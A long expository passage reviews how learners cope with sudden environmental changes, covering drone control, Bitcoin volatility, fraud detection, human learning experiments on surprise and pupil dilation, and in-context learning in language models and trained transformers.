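Real data seldom come with a list of change points, but in robot control, experimenters can cause the change themselves. In *ARCADE*, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) flew a drone weighing about 550 grams in a figure of eight, with a load of up to 175 grams swinging from a cable. Just before the second lap, an electromagnet released the load, so the model that the controller used to predict the drone's motion was suddenly wrong.

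The learner corrects the model during flight. A neural network, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns the drone's state and commands into eight features, and Bayesian regression learns how these features relate to the model's prediction errors. At each step the learner considers two possibilities. If nothing has changed, it keeps the earlier evidence at full weight, and if something has, it multiplies that weight by a factor below 1. It keeps the 15 most probable histories of changes and averages their predictions.

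The most informative comparison is with the same learner without discounting. Each version flew ten times in each of nine combinations of load and speed. The table gives the average distance from the planned path, in metres, for the easiest and hardest combinations.

| Controller | 75 g load, 0.5 m/s | 175 g load, 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, no learning | 0.086 | 0.269 |
| Best rival that learns (a neural network) | 0.077 | 0.178 |
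| Yadav and colleagues, no discounting | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| Yadav and colleagues, discounting after changes | 0.054 | 0.120 |

Discounting reduced the error by 11% to 18% in all nine combinations. But even without discounting, about nine tenths of the improvement over the fixed model remained in the hardest combination, and two thirds in the easiest.

Discounting mattered more in a simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Yadav and colleagues pushed the cart and made both cart and pole 10% lighter at set times. The prediction error was 5.83 with discounting and 10.28 without it. On real flights with a load of constant weight, there was no drop to detect, and the learner's predictions were only about 1% better than the best rival's.

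These flights do not show whether detecting the change is what helps. Yadav and colleagues describe the response to a change as a reset, but in the drone experiments they set the factor so that a detected change leaves 99.4% of the weight of earlier evidence. The drone receives 30 commands per second. If the learner updates as often, and decides at every step for a full second that a change has occurred, it still keeps 83% of the weight. The learner therefore forgets only gently when it detects a change, and the experiment had no version with a constant forgetting factor to show whether steady gentle forgetting would have done as well. The flights also tested only one kind of abrupt change, once per flight, at a time the experimenters chose.

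### Bitcoin's volatility

In financial data nobody knows when the changes happened, or whether there were any. Jeong and colleagues applied their learner to Bitcoin prices from January 2015 to November 2025. The learner can discount its regression coefficients and its noise estimate separately. It predicts realized volatility, a measure of how much the price moved within each half hour, using eleven indicators, such as recent trading volume and whether it is daytime in the US. It also accounts for the correlation with the previous 100 half hours. The 191,183 observations arrive in 142 batches, most four weeks long.

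Jeong and colleagues set the prior probability of a change at about 0.00005 per batch for the coefficients and the same for the noise, so the expected number of changes over the whole period was about 0.007 for each. The learner nevertheless inferred a change in the coefficients in the batches beginning on 13 May 2021 and 26 September 2024, and a change in the noise in nine batches. In May 2021 it discounted only its beliefs about the coefficients, with a probability of 0.0001 that the noise had changed too. In September 2024 it probably discounted its beliefs about both. The most visible difference afterwards was that US trading hours added much more to volatility than before.

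Given such strong prior odds, the old coefficients must have fitted the new batches very badly. But in a model that allows only stable periods and sudden changes, a poor fit could come from a slow drift, a few extreme days or a missing indicator as well as from a switch. Jeong and colleagues warn that the events they mention, the market slump of May 2021 and the approval of US Bitcoin funds in January 2024, are not established causes. The approval came eight months before the change it might explain.

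Matching detected change points to news stories is weak evidence that the changes were real. *SCAN* (2026), which presents another method for detecting changes, sets its Bitcoin change points beside Reuters stories from about the same day. Some of these stories only report the price movement itself, such as a fall below $6,000 in November 2018, so they cannot independently confirm a change. Bitcoin news is also so frequent that almost any date would have a match.

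The two sets of dates agree only in part. *SCAN* reports a change on 17 May 2021, within the batch that Jeong and colleagues flagged, but none between February and November 2024. The methods may respond to different features of the price, and there is no true list of changes to show which is right.

Jeong and colleagues did not report forecast errors or run a competing method on the Bitcoin data, so the application shows no measured gain. Their evidence for partial forgetting comes from simulations. They generated sequences of 25,000 or 50,000 observations with four or ten changes, which alternated between the coefficients and the noise, and compared their learner with a version that can only discount both together. Counting alarms of any type, their learner detected 99% of the changes and the other version detected 59%. For changes in the noise alone, the shares were 98% and 17%.

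A Bayesian calculation explains the size of this drop. Suppose the noise variance doubles. One batch of 250 observations then supplies about 40 nats of evidence for the change. But a learner that discounts everything must also widen its belief about 30 coefficients, which lowers its predictive fit by roughly 50 to 70 nats, so it fits better if it keeps the outdated noise estimate.

The comparison with two existing detectors, FOCuS and fxmonitor, is harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues set all the alarm thresholds on sequences without changes, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of them. Their learner then detected changes more consistently than either detector over 16 scenarios. FOCuS, which is much faster, was competitive in several scenarios but missed many changes in two where the changes were weak and the errors strongly correlated. Some of the learner's lead may come from modelling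 that correlation, since the other two detectors worked on the raw data. The simulated changes also always fell exactly between batches, as the learner assumes.

### Fraud at an online shop

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that combines the risk scores from several fraud detectors into one probability of fraud. It learns a weight for each detector from orders whose outcome is already known. To stay responsive to new orders, the system multiplies each correction to the weights by a number a above 1. This also makes the variance, which measures uncertainty about the weights, shrink more slowly. If an ordinary update would reduce the variance by 10%, setting a = 1.5 makes the correction 50% larger and reduces the variance by only 7.5%. If a is above 2, the variance grows.

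Butler and colleagues isolated the effect of forgetting only in an artificial example, in which two detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, swap roles after 30 steps. The losses of all three versions of the learner jump at the swap. The version with fixed weights never recovers. The other two do, and the one with forgetting recovers faster. This is the expected result, and they call the example a sanity check.

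The evidence from the live system is a graph of losses from missed fraud with and without FraudFox. Losses were visibly lower with it, but the published curves are smoothed, and Butler and colleagues give no figure for the saving. The comparison also combines several changes. FraudFox replaces a fixed blend of detectors with one that keeps learning, and it can give extra weight to orders just below the threshold for investigation, where fraudsters tend to gather once they have probed the rules. Forgetting may therefore account for much or little of the reduction in losses.

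Rerunning the system on old orders with forgetting turned off would only partly answer the question. In the other tests, the environment changes regardless of what the learner believes. Fraudsters, however, adapt to which orders the shop blocks, so the old orders reflect the decisions of the system running at the time. A clean test would have to run both versions on live orders at once, and even then a fraudster blocked by one version could try again under the other.

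## Experiments on people

Researchers have to infer a person's learning rule from predictions, choices, confidence ratings and bodily signals such as pupil size. Someone who averaged like the naive learner would respond less and less to new observations, even after a switch. Someone who discounted old beliefs would learn faster after a switch, but would have to relearn an environment that came back. Someone who remembered each environment separately would also adapt quickly, and would recover the old behavior almost at once when an old environment returned.

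In most experiments, people learn faster after a change, which rules out plain averaging. Few experiments let an old environment return, so most cannot show whether people discount old beliefs or store them for later use.

### Faster learning when the world changes

In 2007 Behrens and colleagues published an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between two options, one of which paid off on each trial. In a stable phase, the better option won 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, it won 80% of the time, but the two options swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. People had a higher learning rate in the volatile phase. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, followed a Bayesian learner's estimate of the volatility.

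This comparison covers whole phases, so it does not show how people react to a single surprising outcome. Nassar and colleagues studied that in 2010, using the number task with the jumping centre. A number influenced the next prediction more if it was far from what the person had expected, and less if the person had seen many similar numbers. People varied widely in how strongly they reacted. A simplified Bayesian learner could reproduce these differences if each person was assumed to have their own belief about how often the centre jumps.

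In 2012 the same group measured people's pupils during a similar task. Pupils widened briefly after numbers that suggested a jump, and their size before a number reflected how uncertain the person should have been about the centre. Together, these predicted how much the next number would influence the person. Changing pupil size by a means unrelated to the numbers also changed how much people learned from them. Pupil size is a rough indicator of arousal, so this suggests that arousal helps set the learning rate.

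Sudden changes also affect people more than gradual ones. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* reports that people's learning rate was 0.165 higher when a target value jumped than when it moved gradually. The rate rose by about 0.54 once the prediction error passed a threshold, and errors of that size occurred mostly after jumps.

### Why a rising learning rate proves little

A rise in a person's learning rate after a switch is not enough to show that the person is estimating the probability of a change, as the exact learner does. In *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, Heilbron and Meyniel (2019) simulated a learner that expects changes and a learner with a constant forgetting factor, which never considers whether a change has happened, on a task like that of Behrens and colleagues. The forgetting learner's apparent learning rate also rose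 after every change point, although by less than that of the learner that expected changes.

The two-exit room shows how this can happen. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 and a Beta(1, 1) prior, the learner's estimate for the left door is 0.864 after a long stay in environment A. A right exit then moves the estimate by 4.7% of the prediction error and a left exit by 3.3%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5. Right exits become nine times as common after a switch to B, so the average learning rate rises from about 3.5% to 4.6% even though the rule stays the same.

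The number task is more informative, because a single extreme number can multiply people's learning rate several times. Even there, people may use an approximation that takes little computation. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, found that a few fixed learning rates, mixed in changing proportions, matched people's predictions. In their later correction, a mixture with few components is still the best fit.

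### Confidence that resets

Heilbron and Meyniel looked for behavior that only a learner with a concept of change would show. In their experiment, 23 people saw or heard long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. Two transition probabilities generated each sequence, the probability that A follows A and the probability that B follows B. The two were independent but changed at the same moments, and the participants knew this. Occasionally, the participants estimated the probability of the next stimulus and rated their confidence in the estimate.

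Suppose A has rarely repeated so far, and then ten As appear in a row. The run is direct evidence about what follows A, but not about what follows B. A learner that forgets at a constant rate treats the two probabilities separately, so the run has no special effect on its confidence about B. A learner that infers a change point concludes that both probabilities have changed, so it loses confidence in its estimates of both.

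People's confidence dropped in the way the second learner predicts. Their reports of both probabilities and confidence also fitted this learner better overall. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015) had already shown, in an experiment of the same type, that confidence ratings carry information about the learning process.

The ratings were noisy, however. Their average correlation with the ideal learner's estimates was 0.56 for probabilities and 0.19 for confidence. The participants knew in advance that both probabilities would change together, so the experiment shows that people can use such knowledge, but not that they would discover the link by themselves.

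### Two swapped pictures

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, used a task closer to the maze. Twelve people moved between ten pictures by clicking on one of four disks under each, looking for an eleventh picture, the goal. Seven pictures formed a path. At each, one disk led forward, one did nothing and two led to three "trap" pictures, from which only one disk led back to the start. Reaching the goal by random clicking would take about 10,000 clicks. People needed 118 on average the first time, and fewer than 20 after that.

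After people had reached the goal five times, the third and seventh pictures on the path swapped places without notice. The next search took 68 clicks on average. People kept choosing the right disks at the unchanged pictures and soon learned new ones at the swapped pictures, so they did not discard everything they knew after the surprise. Jeong and colleagues built this selective forgetting into their algorithm, but here it needs no special mechanism, because a learner that keeps separate estimates for each picture gets surprising results only at some of them.

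Xu and colleagues fitted 13 models to the clicks, including one that chose at random. In the best model, surprise raised the learning rate from 0.06 after an expected transition to more than eight times that after a very surprising one. Models with a constant learning rate fitted the clicks after the swap significantly worse. The maze simulation did not include this comparison.

People seemed to build a map of which click leads where, but they rarely used it to plan. Most of their choices came from a simpler, habit-like system that learns the value of each click from experience. In the model, the map mainly served to detect surprising transitions, which then sped up learning in the habit-like system. Brain-wave recordings from ten of the participants showed a response to surprise about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The response to novelty, meaning how rarely the person had seen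 a picture, had a different time course.

With 12 people and a single swap, the experiment shows little about how individuals differ. The pictures also never swapped back, so it could not test whether anyone remembered the original path.

### How close people come to an ideal observer

Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner (2025), in *How relevant is the prior?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 29 people saw and heard a sequence of stimuli at positions along a half-circle. The positions scattered around a centre with a standard deviation of 10° or 20°. Before each stimulus, the centre had a 15% chance of jumping to a random place. The sequence stopped without warning, and people then indicated where they expected the next stimulus.

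An ideal observer combines the latest position with the earlier ones only if they probably share a centre. If the scatter is 10° and the observer has seen one stimulus since the last jump, the formula that Meijer and colleagues use gives a 91% probability that the next stimulus has the same centre when it appears 20° from the first. The probability falls to 35% at 40° and 5% at 50°.

People broadly behaved this way. They shifted their answer from the latest position towards the earlier ones when the gap was small, and the shift faded gradually as the gap grew. The gradual change suggests that people weigh the possibilities of a jump and no jump instead of committing to one.

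But people relied too little on the earlier positions. At a gap of 10° in the low-noise condition, the typical answer moved about 2.7° towards the earlier position, whereas the formula gives about 4.8°. With the larger scatter and a gap of 20°, the typical answer moved 2.3°, whereas the formula gives about 9°.

People also gained little from longer periods between jumps. With a scatter of 10°, someone who knew exactly when the jumps occurred would have an average error of 8.0° after one stimulus and 3.6° after five. People's errors fell from the first stimulus to the second, then stopped falling. Their average error was even larger than that of an observer that always repeats the latest position, although Meijer and colleagues attributed this to imprecise responses. When they removed the random part of the responses, people's average error was smaller than that observer's.

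The model fitted people best when it assumed that they expected jumps to be much more frequent than they were. Each person's overestimate was consistent across the two noise levels, with a correlation of 0.81. The high fitted hazard rate may reflect poor memory rather than a belief in frequent jumps, since someone who remembers earlier positions poorly should also rely on them less.

In one respect, people almost completely ignored the hazard rate. The next stimulus might follow another jump, so an ideal observer minimising squared error should shift its predictions towards the middle of the half-circle. People made almost no such shift and reported where they thought the centre was now.

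A related study of people locating sounds, *Bayesian prior uncertainty and surprisal elicit distinct neural patterns during sound localization*, found that people did rely more on earlier positions as a stay went on. In both studies people used earlier observations selectively, but the findings differ on whether people continue to benefit from a longer record.

### Seeing changes in a stable world

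Researchers found long ago that people expect too many changes. In many laboratory tasks, people press one of two buttons depending on which of two stimuli appears. Even when the order is random, they respond faster to a stimulus that continues a recent pattern, such as a run of repetitions or an alternation. In 2008 Yu and Cohen explained this with a Bayesian learner that assumes the stimulus probabilities can change at any time. Such a learner gives recent stimuli more weight and so finds short-lived patterns in random sequences.

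If a learner multiplies its counts by 0.8 after each toss of a fair coin, four heads in a row raise its estimate for heads from 0.50 to 0.80. A naive learner that has seen 1,000 tosses moves only to 0.502. The forgetting learner's overreaction loses it only about 0.06 nats per toss, whereas a naive learner in the two-exit room loses 0.37 nats per visit if the room keeps switching. Someone who does not know whether their environment switches may therefore do well to expect change.

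Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that participants may assume the environment is changing even when the experimenter keeps it constant. People also seem to track transition probabilities even when each stimulus is independent of the last. An experimenter who assumes a naive learner in a stable task can therefore compute the wrong surprise for every stimulus.

How often people think the world changes also depends on what they are doing. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, by Weiss, Chambon and colleagues, compared two forms of the same switching task. In one, people inferred the hidden state from cues they watched, and in the other from uncertain outcomes of their own actions. They perceived the environment as more stable when they interacted with it, even though the probabilities were the same. No single personal hazard rate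 can therefore describe someone in both forms of the task.

### Noise or volatility?

In theory, a learner can also expect too much change because it mistakes noise for volatility, as one of Piray and Daw's simulated learners did. If people made the same mistake, those who overestimated the hazard rate should have underestimated the noise. Meijer and colleagues found no such pattern. The correlation between the two estimates was −0.04 with little noise and −0.02 with more, and most people estimated the noise reasonably accurately.

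Piray and Daw (2024) also tested whether people can tell noise from volatility, in two large experiments that varied them separately. People's learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, as they should, so people can distinguish the two, at least on average. Some individuals may still confuse them, and confusion may also occur in tasks with only two outcomes, where the noise can't vary on its own.

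### Reacting too little

People can also be too slow to change their minds. A standard demonstration from the 1960s uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 are red. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.97, but people typically say 0.7 or 0.8. The conservative rule of Phillips and Edwards describes this well.

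Moens and Zénon note that animals and people become less willing to change a behavior the longer it has been rewarded. A naive learner behaves similarly, but Moens and Zénon interpret the finding as evidence that the brain estimates how stable the environment is and lowers its learning rate accordingly, as their own model does. The two explanations predict different recoveries after a change. A naive learner needs many more observations to recover after a long stable period than after a short one, whereas a learner that has inferred a low hazard rate can abandon its old belief after a few strong contradictions.

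In both the poker-chip task and the half-circle task, people seem to get less from a long record than an ideal observer would. The results seem opposite, since people trust new evidence too little with the chips and old evidence too little in the half-circle task. But the bag of chips never changes, so every chip counts equally, and a person who forgot early chips or expected the bag to be switched would also end up with too weak a belief.

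Results generally depend on the choice of task. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* finds that common versions of the two-option task produce different patterns of belief updating. It criticizes most models for assuming in advance that learning must rise or fall steadily with surprise, uncertainty or volatility.

### Recalling an old environment

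The clearest evidence for storing comes from studies of movement. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert had people reach for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. People learned to push back. After they had practiced for a long time against a push in one direction, the robot briefly pushed the other way, until their compensation had returned to about zero. The robot then held the hand on a straight track, so that people felt no errors, and measured how hard they pressed against the sides of the track.

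The compensation for the first push reappeared without any new practice, whereas a learner with a single estimate would have pressed with no force. Heald and colleagues explain this with a model in which the learner has stored both pushes. The straight track gives little information about which push is active, so the learner's belief drifts back towards the push it has met most often.

A rival explanation is that people have no separate memories but learn through two simultaneous processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and another that does both slowly. On this account, the brief opposite push reverses the fast process but not the slow one, so the original compensation reappears as the fast process fades. Heald and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure but letting people feel the original push on only two reaches during the final phase. The original compensation returned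 quickly and lasted, as it would if those reaches had reminded people which environment they were in. The two-process model did not reproduce this.

In another experiment, the robot usually paired each push with the same visual cue, but sometimes with the wrong one. A single reach changed a memory most if both the cue and the push matched it, and by an intermediate amount if only one did. People therefore seem to divide what they learn among their memories according to how likely each one is to apply, as the expectation-maximisation learner does with its tables.

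These results concern movements, which people may store differently from facts or probabilities. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence about predictions. On each trial, 63 people saw two colored patches, reproduced the colors from memory and predicted the next ones. In one block, the average color occasionally jumped to a new value and stayed there. In the other, it drifted slowly, but an unrelated "oddball" color occasionally appeared for one trial. People knew which block they were in.

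People learned more from a surprising color that signalled a jump, and less from one that was probably an oddball. After an oddball, the best response is to return to the earlier expectation, so people must remember it through the surprise. Li and colleagues found that pupils also widened while people were making their next prediction, in a way that fits a mental return to the earlier state. However, people had to remember the expectation for only one trial. A stronger test would bring back an environment after a long absence and measure how many observations people need to recover their old predictions.

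### What a widening pupil means

The oddball block is also evidence that surprise doesn't always make people discard old beliefs. In both blocks, surprising colors widened people's pupils and increased an early part of the P300, a brain response that peaks roughly 300 to 450 milliseconds after an unexpected event. This brain response went with slower learning in the oddball block and faster learning in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal marks a switch to a different mental context, and that what people then learn depends on whether they expect the new context to last. This agrees with the exact formulas, in which the same Bayes factor surprise speeds up learning if changes last and slows it down if surprising observations are outliers.

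Other studies show that pupil responses depend on the setting, so a wider pupil does not directly reflect any one measure of surprise. In *Tonal Surprisal and Contextual Shifts Evoke Distinct Pupil Dilation* (2026), listeners' pupils widened when one predictable sequence of tones gave way to another, but not when a predictable sequence gave way to an unpredictable one or the reverse. Colizoli et al. (2025) found that pupils may widen or narrow as people gain information, depending on whether average uncertainty is rising or falling over the trials.

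### Telling two kinds of surprise apart

Even a perfect physiological measure of surprise would leave open whether people compute Shannon surprise or Bayes factor surprise, which compares the prior with the present belief. Let c be the probability that the prior gives to the observation. With hazard rate h and Bayes factor surprise S,

Shannon surprise = −ln((1 − h) × c ÷ S + h × c)

If the prior gives every outcome the same probability, c is constant and Shannon surprise always rises with S, so pupil size cannot be used to distinguish the two. Modirshanechi and colleagues list 13 studies that used changing environments, including those of Behrens, Nassar, Heilbron and Xu. Only one, by Glaze and colleagues in 2015, gave outcomes unequal probabilities under the prior.

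Liakoni and colleagues proposed a small change to the number task that would separate the two. When the centre jumps, its new value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of from a uniform range. After each number, people predict the next one and rate their confidence, while the experimenter measures a signal such as pupil size.

The test compares numbers equally far above and below the person's prediction. If someone expects a 1, for example, 0 and 2 are equally surprising in distance, but 0 is more typical of a new centre. The table uses the settings of Liakoni and colleagues' simulation, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a hazard rate of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.5 about the centre.

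| Number observed | Prediction error | Bayes factor surprise | Shannon surprise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| −1 | 2 | 23.1 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.94 | 4.58 |

If the pupil follows Bayes factor surprise, it should widen more for 0 than for 2, and much more for −1 than for 3. If it follows Shannon surprise, it should widen more for 2 than for 0, and more for 3 than for −1. If it widened equally for both numbers in a pair, that would suggest that people ignore the prior. The comparison doesn't require a model of how a person learns, because it uses only their own predictions and confidence ratings.

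Liakoni and colleagues describe a second test, which requires a learning model fitted to each person's predictions. It uses the moments when the prior and the present belief gave the observed number the same probability. Bayes factor surprise is then 1, but Shannon surprise is higher when the shared probability is lower. A signal that stays constant across these moments fits Bayes factor surprise, and one that varies with the probability fits Shannon surprise.

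In simulations of 20 people with 500 observations each, both tests separated the two measures clearly. But real pupil responses are much noisier than simulated surprise, and the first test has to match trials on prediction, error and confidence, which leaves few trials for each comparison. Nobody appears to have published results from either test with human participants.

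## Tests on language models and other transformers

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence piece by piece and predicts the next piece. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier piece influences the prediction. A transformer learns from its prompt when examples in the text it is reading improve its predictions, even though its weights no longer change after training.

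If the data in the prompt switch partway through, a transformer could average everything it has read, discount the older part, or detect the change. Its behavior depends heavily on its training. Some of the transformers below learned from sequences that switch, while the others are language models that learned from ordinary text and had no special training for the task.

### Coins, dice and fitted forgetting factors

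Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small language models a sequence of 100 coin flips written as text. The coin landed on heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the rest. At each step they recorded the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" as the next word. They then fitted the forgetting factor λ so that a learner that discounts its counts would best match these predictions. The last two columns of the table follow from λ.

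| Model | Fitted λ | Effective memory, in flips | Flips to close 90% of the gap after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 25 |

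A naive learner would have λ = 1, so none of these models simply averages the flips. For a single switch of this size in 100 flips, the best constant memory is about nine flips, and three of the models come close to it. The other five forget much faster. At λ = 0.31 the latest flip has 69% of the weight, so the prediction shifts sharply after every result, and the model may be doing little more than repeating the last word it read.

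Gupta and colleagues conclude that models with extra training in following instructions (the "Instruct" versions) generally forget faster. This is true of Gemma and Llama, but Mistral's discount factor rises from 0.69 to 0.91, which means it forgets more slowly.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the test to a die whose favored face changes and to numbers with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean drops from 2 to −2. Each sequence has 100 observations and switches at the 51st. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction training. The fitted discount factor was below 1 for all six models on both tasks.

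They also split each model's error into two parts, the gap between the model and its best-fitting forgetting learner and the gap between that learner and the truth. The first part was typically under 13% of the total, which they take as a sign that the models update well and merely forget. But any learner, however good, is far from the truth for a while after an unannounced switch, so a large second part is little evidence of how well the model updates.

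A single fitted factor also cannot separate steady forgetting from detection. In the task with numbers, an exact change-point learner with a hazard rate of 0.01 and a broad prior (mean 0, standard deviation 3) becomes 87% sure of a switch when a single −2 follows 50 numbers around 2. A learner with a constant λ of 0.9 would move its estimate only a tenth of the way toward −2. Yet fitting one constant factor to the exact learner's predictions would also give a number below 1, because that learner abandons its old data at the switch. A fitted factor below 1 therefore rules out only plain averaging.

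A sequence without a switch would help distinguish steady forgetting from change detection. A learner that forgets steadily should have the same factor there as in a sequence with a switch, while one that detects changes should have a factor much closer to 1. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They show that the internal states of one representative model form two clusters, one before the switch and one after, but the estimates of a learner that forgets steadily would also differ between the two halves.

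The two papers disagree about the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a model paid to a segment of flips and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and the model's distance from the fitted forgetting learner, in one model on one task. They measured this across successive positions in a growing prompt, so the correlation may arise only because both quantities change as the prompt gets longer.

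### From 300 to 700

A language model's full predicted distribution reveals more than its estimate of one probability. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that treats every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token (unit of text), so its prediction for the next token is a distribution over numbers. The prompt held 1,000 numbers drawn around 300, followed by numbers drawn around 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout.

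A naive learner would adapt very slowly here. It would predict a mean of 336 and a standard deviation of 152 after 100 numbers from the second environment, and 500 and 224 after 1,000. The language model's mean moved quickly to 700. Its spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value.

This pattern is some evidence for a restart over steady forgetting. In a learner that forgets at a constant rate, the mean and the spread recover together, because both depend on how much weight the old numbers still have. Once 99% of the weight is on the new numbers, the mean is 696 and the spread is 108, so the spread is unlikely to lag far behind. A learner that restarts is unsure of everything for a while. From an empty prompt, the same model needs about 100 numbers to reproduce the distribution, a delay of the same order. But Sarfati and colleagues compared the model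 only with a learner that expects no change, and did not fit a learner that restarts or one that forgets steadily.

In a second experiment the numbers alternated between the two environments in ten blocks of 1,000. The model adjusted faster at later switches than at early ones, and its predictions took a more direct path from one distribution to the other. Forgetting at a constant rate can't produce this, since adjustment would take the same time at every switch. The model might have learned that switches occur, or it might have recognised environments from earlier blocks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Sarfati and colleagues call the result early evidence.

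Other results also suggest that language models can do more than forget. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on sequences from many artificial hidden Markov models, the kind of process that generates the two-exit room. The language models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum without any training on the task. In a follow-up paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), their predictions often beat those of classical inference algorithms given the same data. Several proposed mechanisms fit some of this behavior, including one that tracks a belief about the hidden state, but nobody had checked any of them against the models' internal activity.

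### Transformers trained on sequences that switch

In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) first ask whether a transformer could carry out the exact Bayesian calculation. In their problem, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the weights change once, at an unknown time. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error averages over the possible change points, as the run-length algorithm of Adams and MacKay does.

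They build a network that computes it:

1. The first layer gives equal attention to everything so far and turns the resulting averages into running totals.
2. The second layer looks up the running total at each possible change point and subtracts it from the latest total, which leaves the sum since that point.
3. The remaining layers compute each candidate's prediction and probability, and then the weighted average.

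The same subtraction works for counts in the two-exit room. If there were 90 left exits by visit 100 and 91 by visit 110, there was one in the last ten visits, so the learner doesn't need a separate record for a stay that might have begun at visit 101.

According to the theorem, for any desired accuracy, some transformer approximates the ideal prediction that closely. The number of layers doesn't grow with the number of possible change points, but the number of attention heads (units that each look up one thing) does. A network that knows the change point needs only one lookup. The proof sketch wrongly treats the probability of the data before each candidate change point as the same for all of them, and so drops it. This looks easy to repair because the running totals at those points are already available. The theorem covers only a single change and doesn't establish whether training would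 find such a network.

Transformers of the GPT-2 type were trained from scratch on sequences of 30 examples, with a change somewhere between the 10th and the 20th. On 5,000 test sequences that all changed at the 12th example, the network's error rose at the switch to almost ten times that of a predictor with no data, then fell over several observations. Throughout, it stayed close to the error of exact averaging over possible change points. A second task, in which each state of a system depends on the one before, gave the same result.

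The networks also learned in training how the weights change at a switch. In one variant the new weights were nearly the old ones with their signs reversed, and a network told the change point in advance used the old data to predict the new, matching the best Bayesian method. A learner that only discounts old data would have lost this information. But every test sequence contained exactly one change, in the range the networks had seen in training, so the tests don't cover sequences with no change or with three.

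Qin, Jiang and Zhu prove in *Learning to Adapt* (2026) that, in drifting environments, simplified attention with a gate reaches lower errors than the same attention without one, because the gate can learn to favor recent examples. For tasks where a transformer must choose actions, *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the features that let it forget outdated data and restart.

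### Forecasts with the dates supplied

Dudley and colleagues also ran tests on real data. They used TabPFN, a transformer already trained to make predictions from tables, and added a column giving the distance to a known change, so here the model did not have to find the change itself.

The first data set covers infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, cut into windows of 30 steps around policy changes. The model forecast the next three steps. With the extra column, its error was about 25% lower for forecasts made just before a change, when the three steps spanned it. The advantage faded as data from the new environment came in. All versions also had a column for whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases.

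In the second test, the model predicted the next day's values of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 index, although the paper's abstract describes the task as forecasting volatility. Knowing the distance to the nearest announcement by the US central bank lowered the model's average error for both. These tests show that a pretrained model can use the date of a switch, but they do not test whether it could have noticed the switch by itself.

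### When none of the hypotheses fits

A naive learner's set of hypotheses is too small for a switching environment. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when the benefits of a larger set outweigh its drawbacks.

The learner sees inputs numbered 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1 that noise flips 8% of the time. Its ordinary hypotheses are thresholds, such as "label 1 from input 4 upwards". A larger set, which is more demanding to use, adds intervals, such as "label 1 from input 4 to input 14". A surprising label may be noise, a quirk of one input, a threshold that has moved, or a sign that the true rule is an interval.

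In one example, a threshold at 4 fits every label except two at input 15. The interval explanation then has a probability of 0.71 and the single-exception explanation 0.21, but the best action also depends on the next input, the number of rounds left and the penalty for expanding. With 30 rounds left and a penalty of 4 nats, it is best to expand if the next input is 2, but to wait for the label if it is 16, where the two explanations predict different labels. Expanding is the best action only if its expected gain per round, multiplied by the rounds left, exceeds the penalty plus the value of the best alternative.

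Small transformers trained in this environment learned the boundary almost perfectly. They lost 0.04 to 0.09 nats per episode compared with the reference policy, while a rule that expands at a fixed amount of evidence lost 1.19. The version trained only on its score, without the correct actions, also did well.

Li and colleagues tested thirteen pretrained language models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the points where the reference policy expands its set of hypotheses, the models' label predictions had already moved towards the interval rule in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the thirteen never chose to expand there. The shift in their predictions was also too small, and it resembled that of a learner that thinks the threshold has moved, when in fact the right hypothesis was missing from the set.

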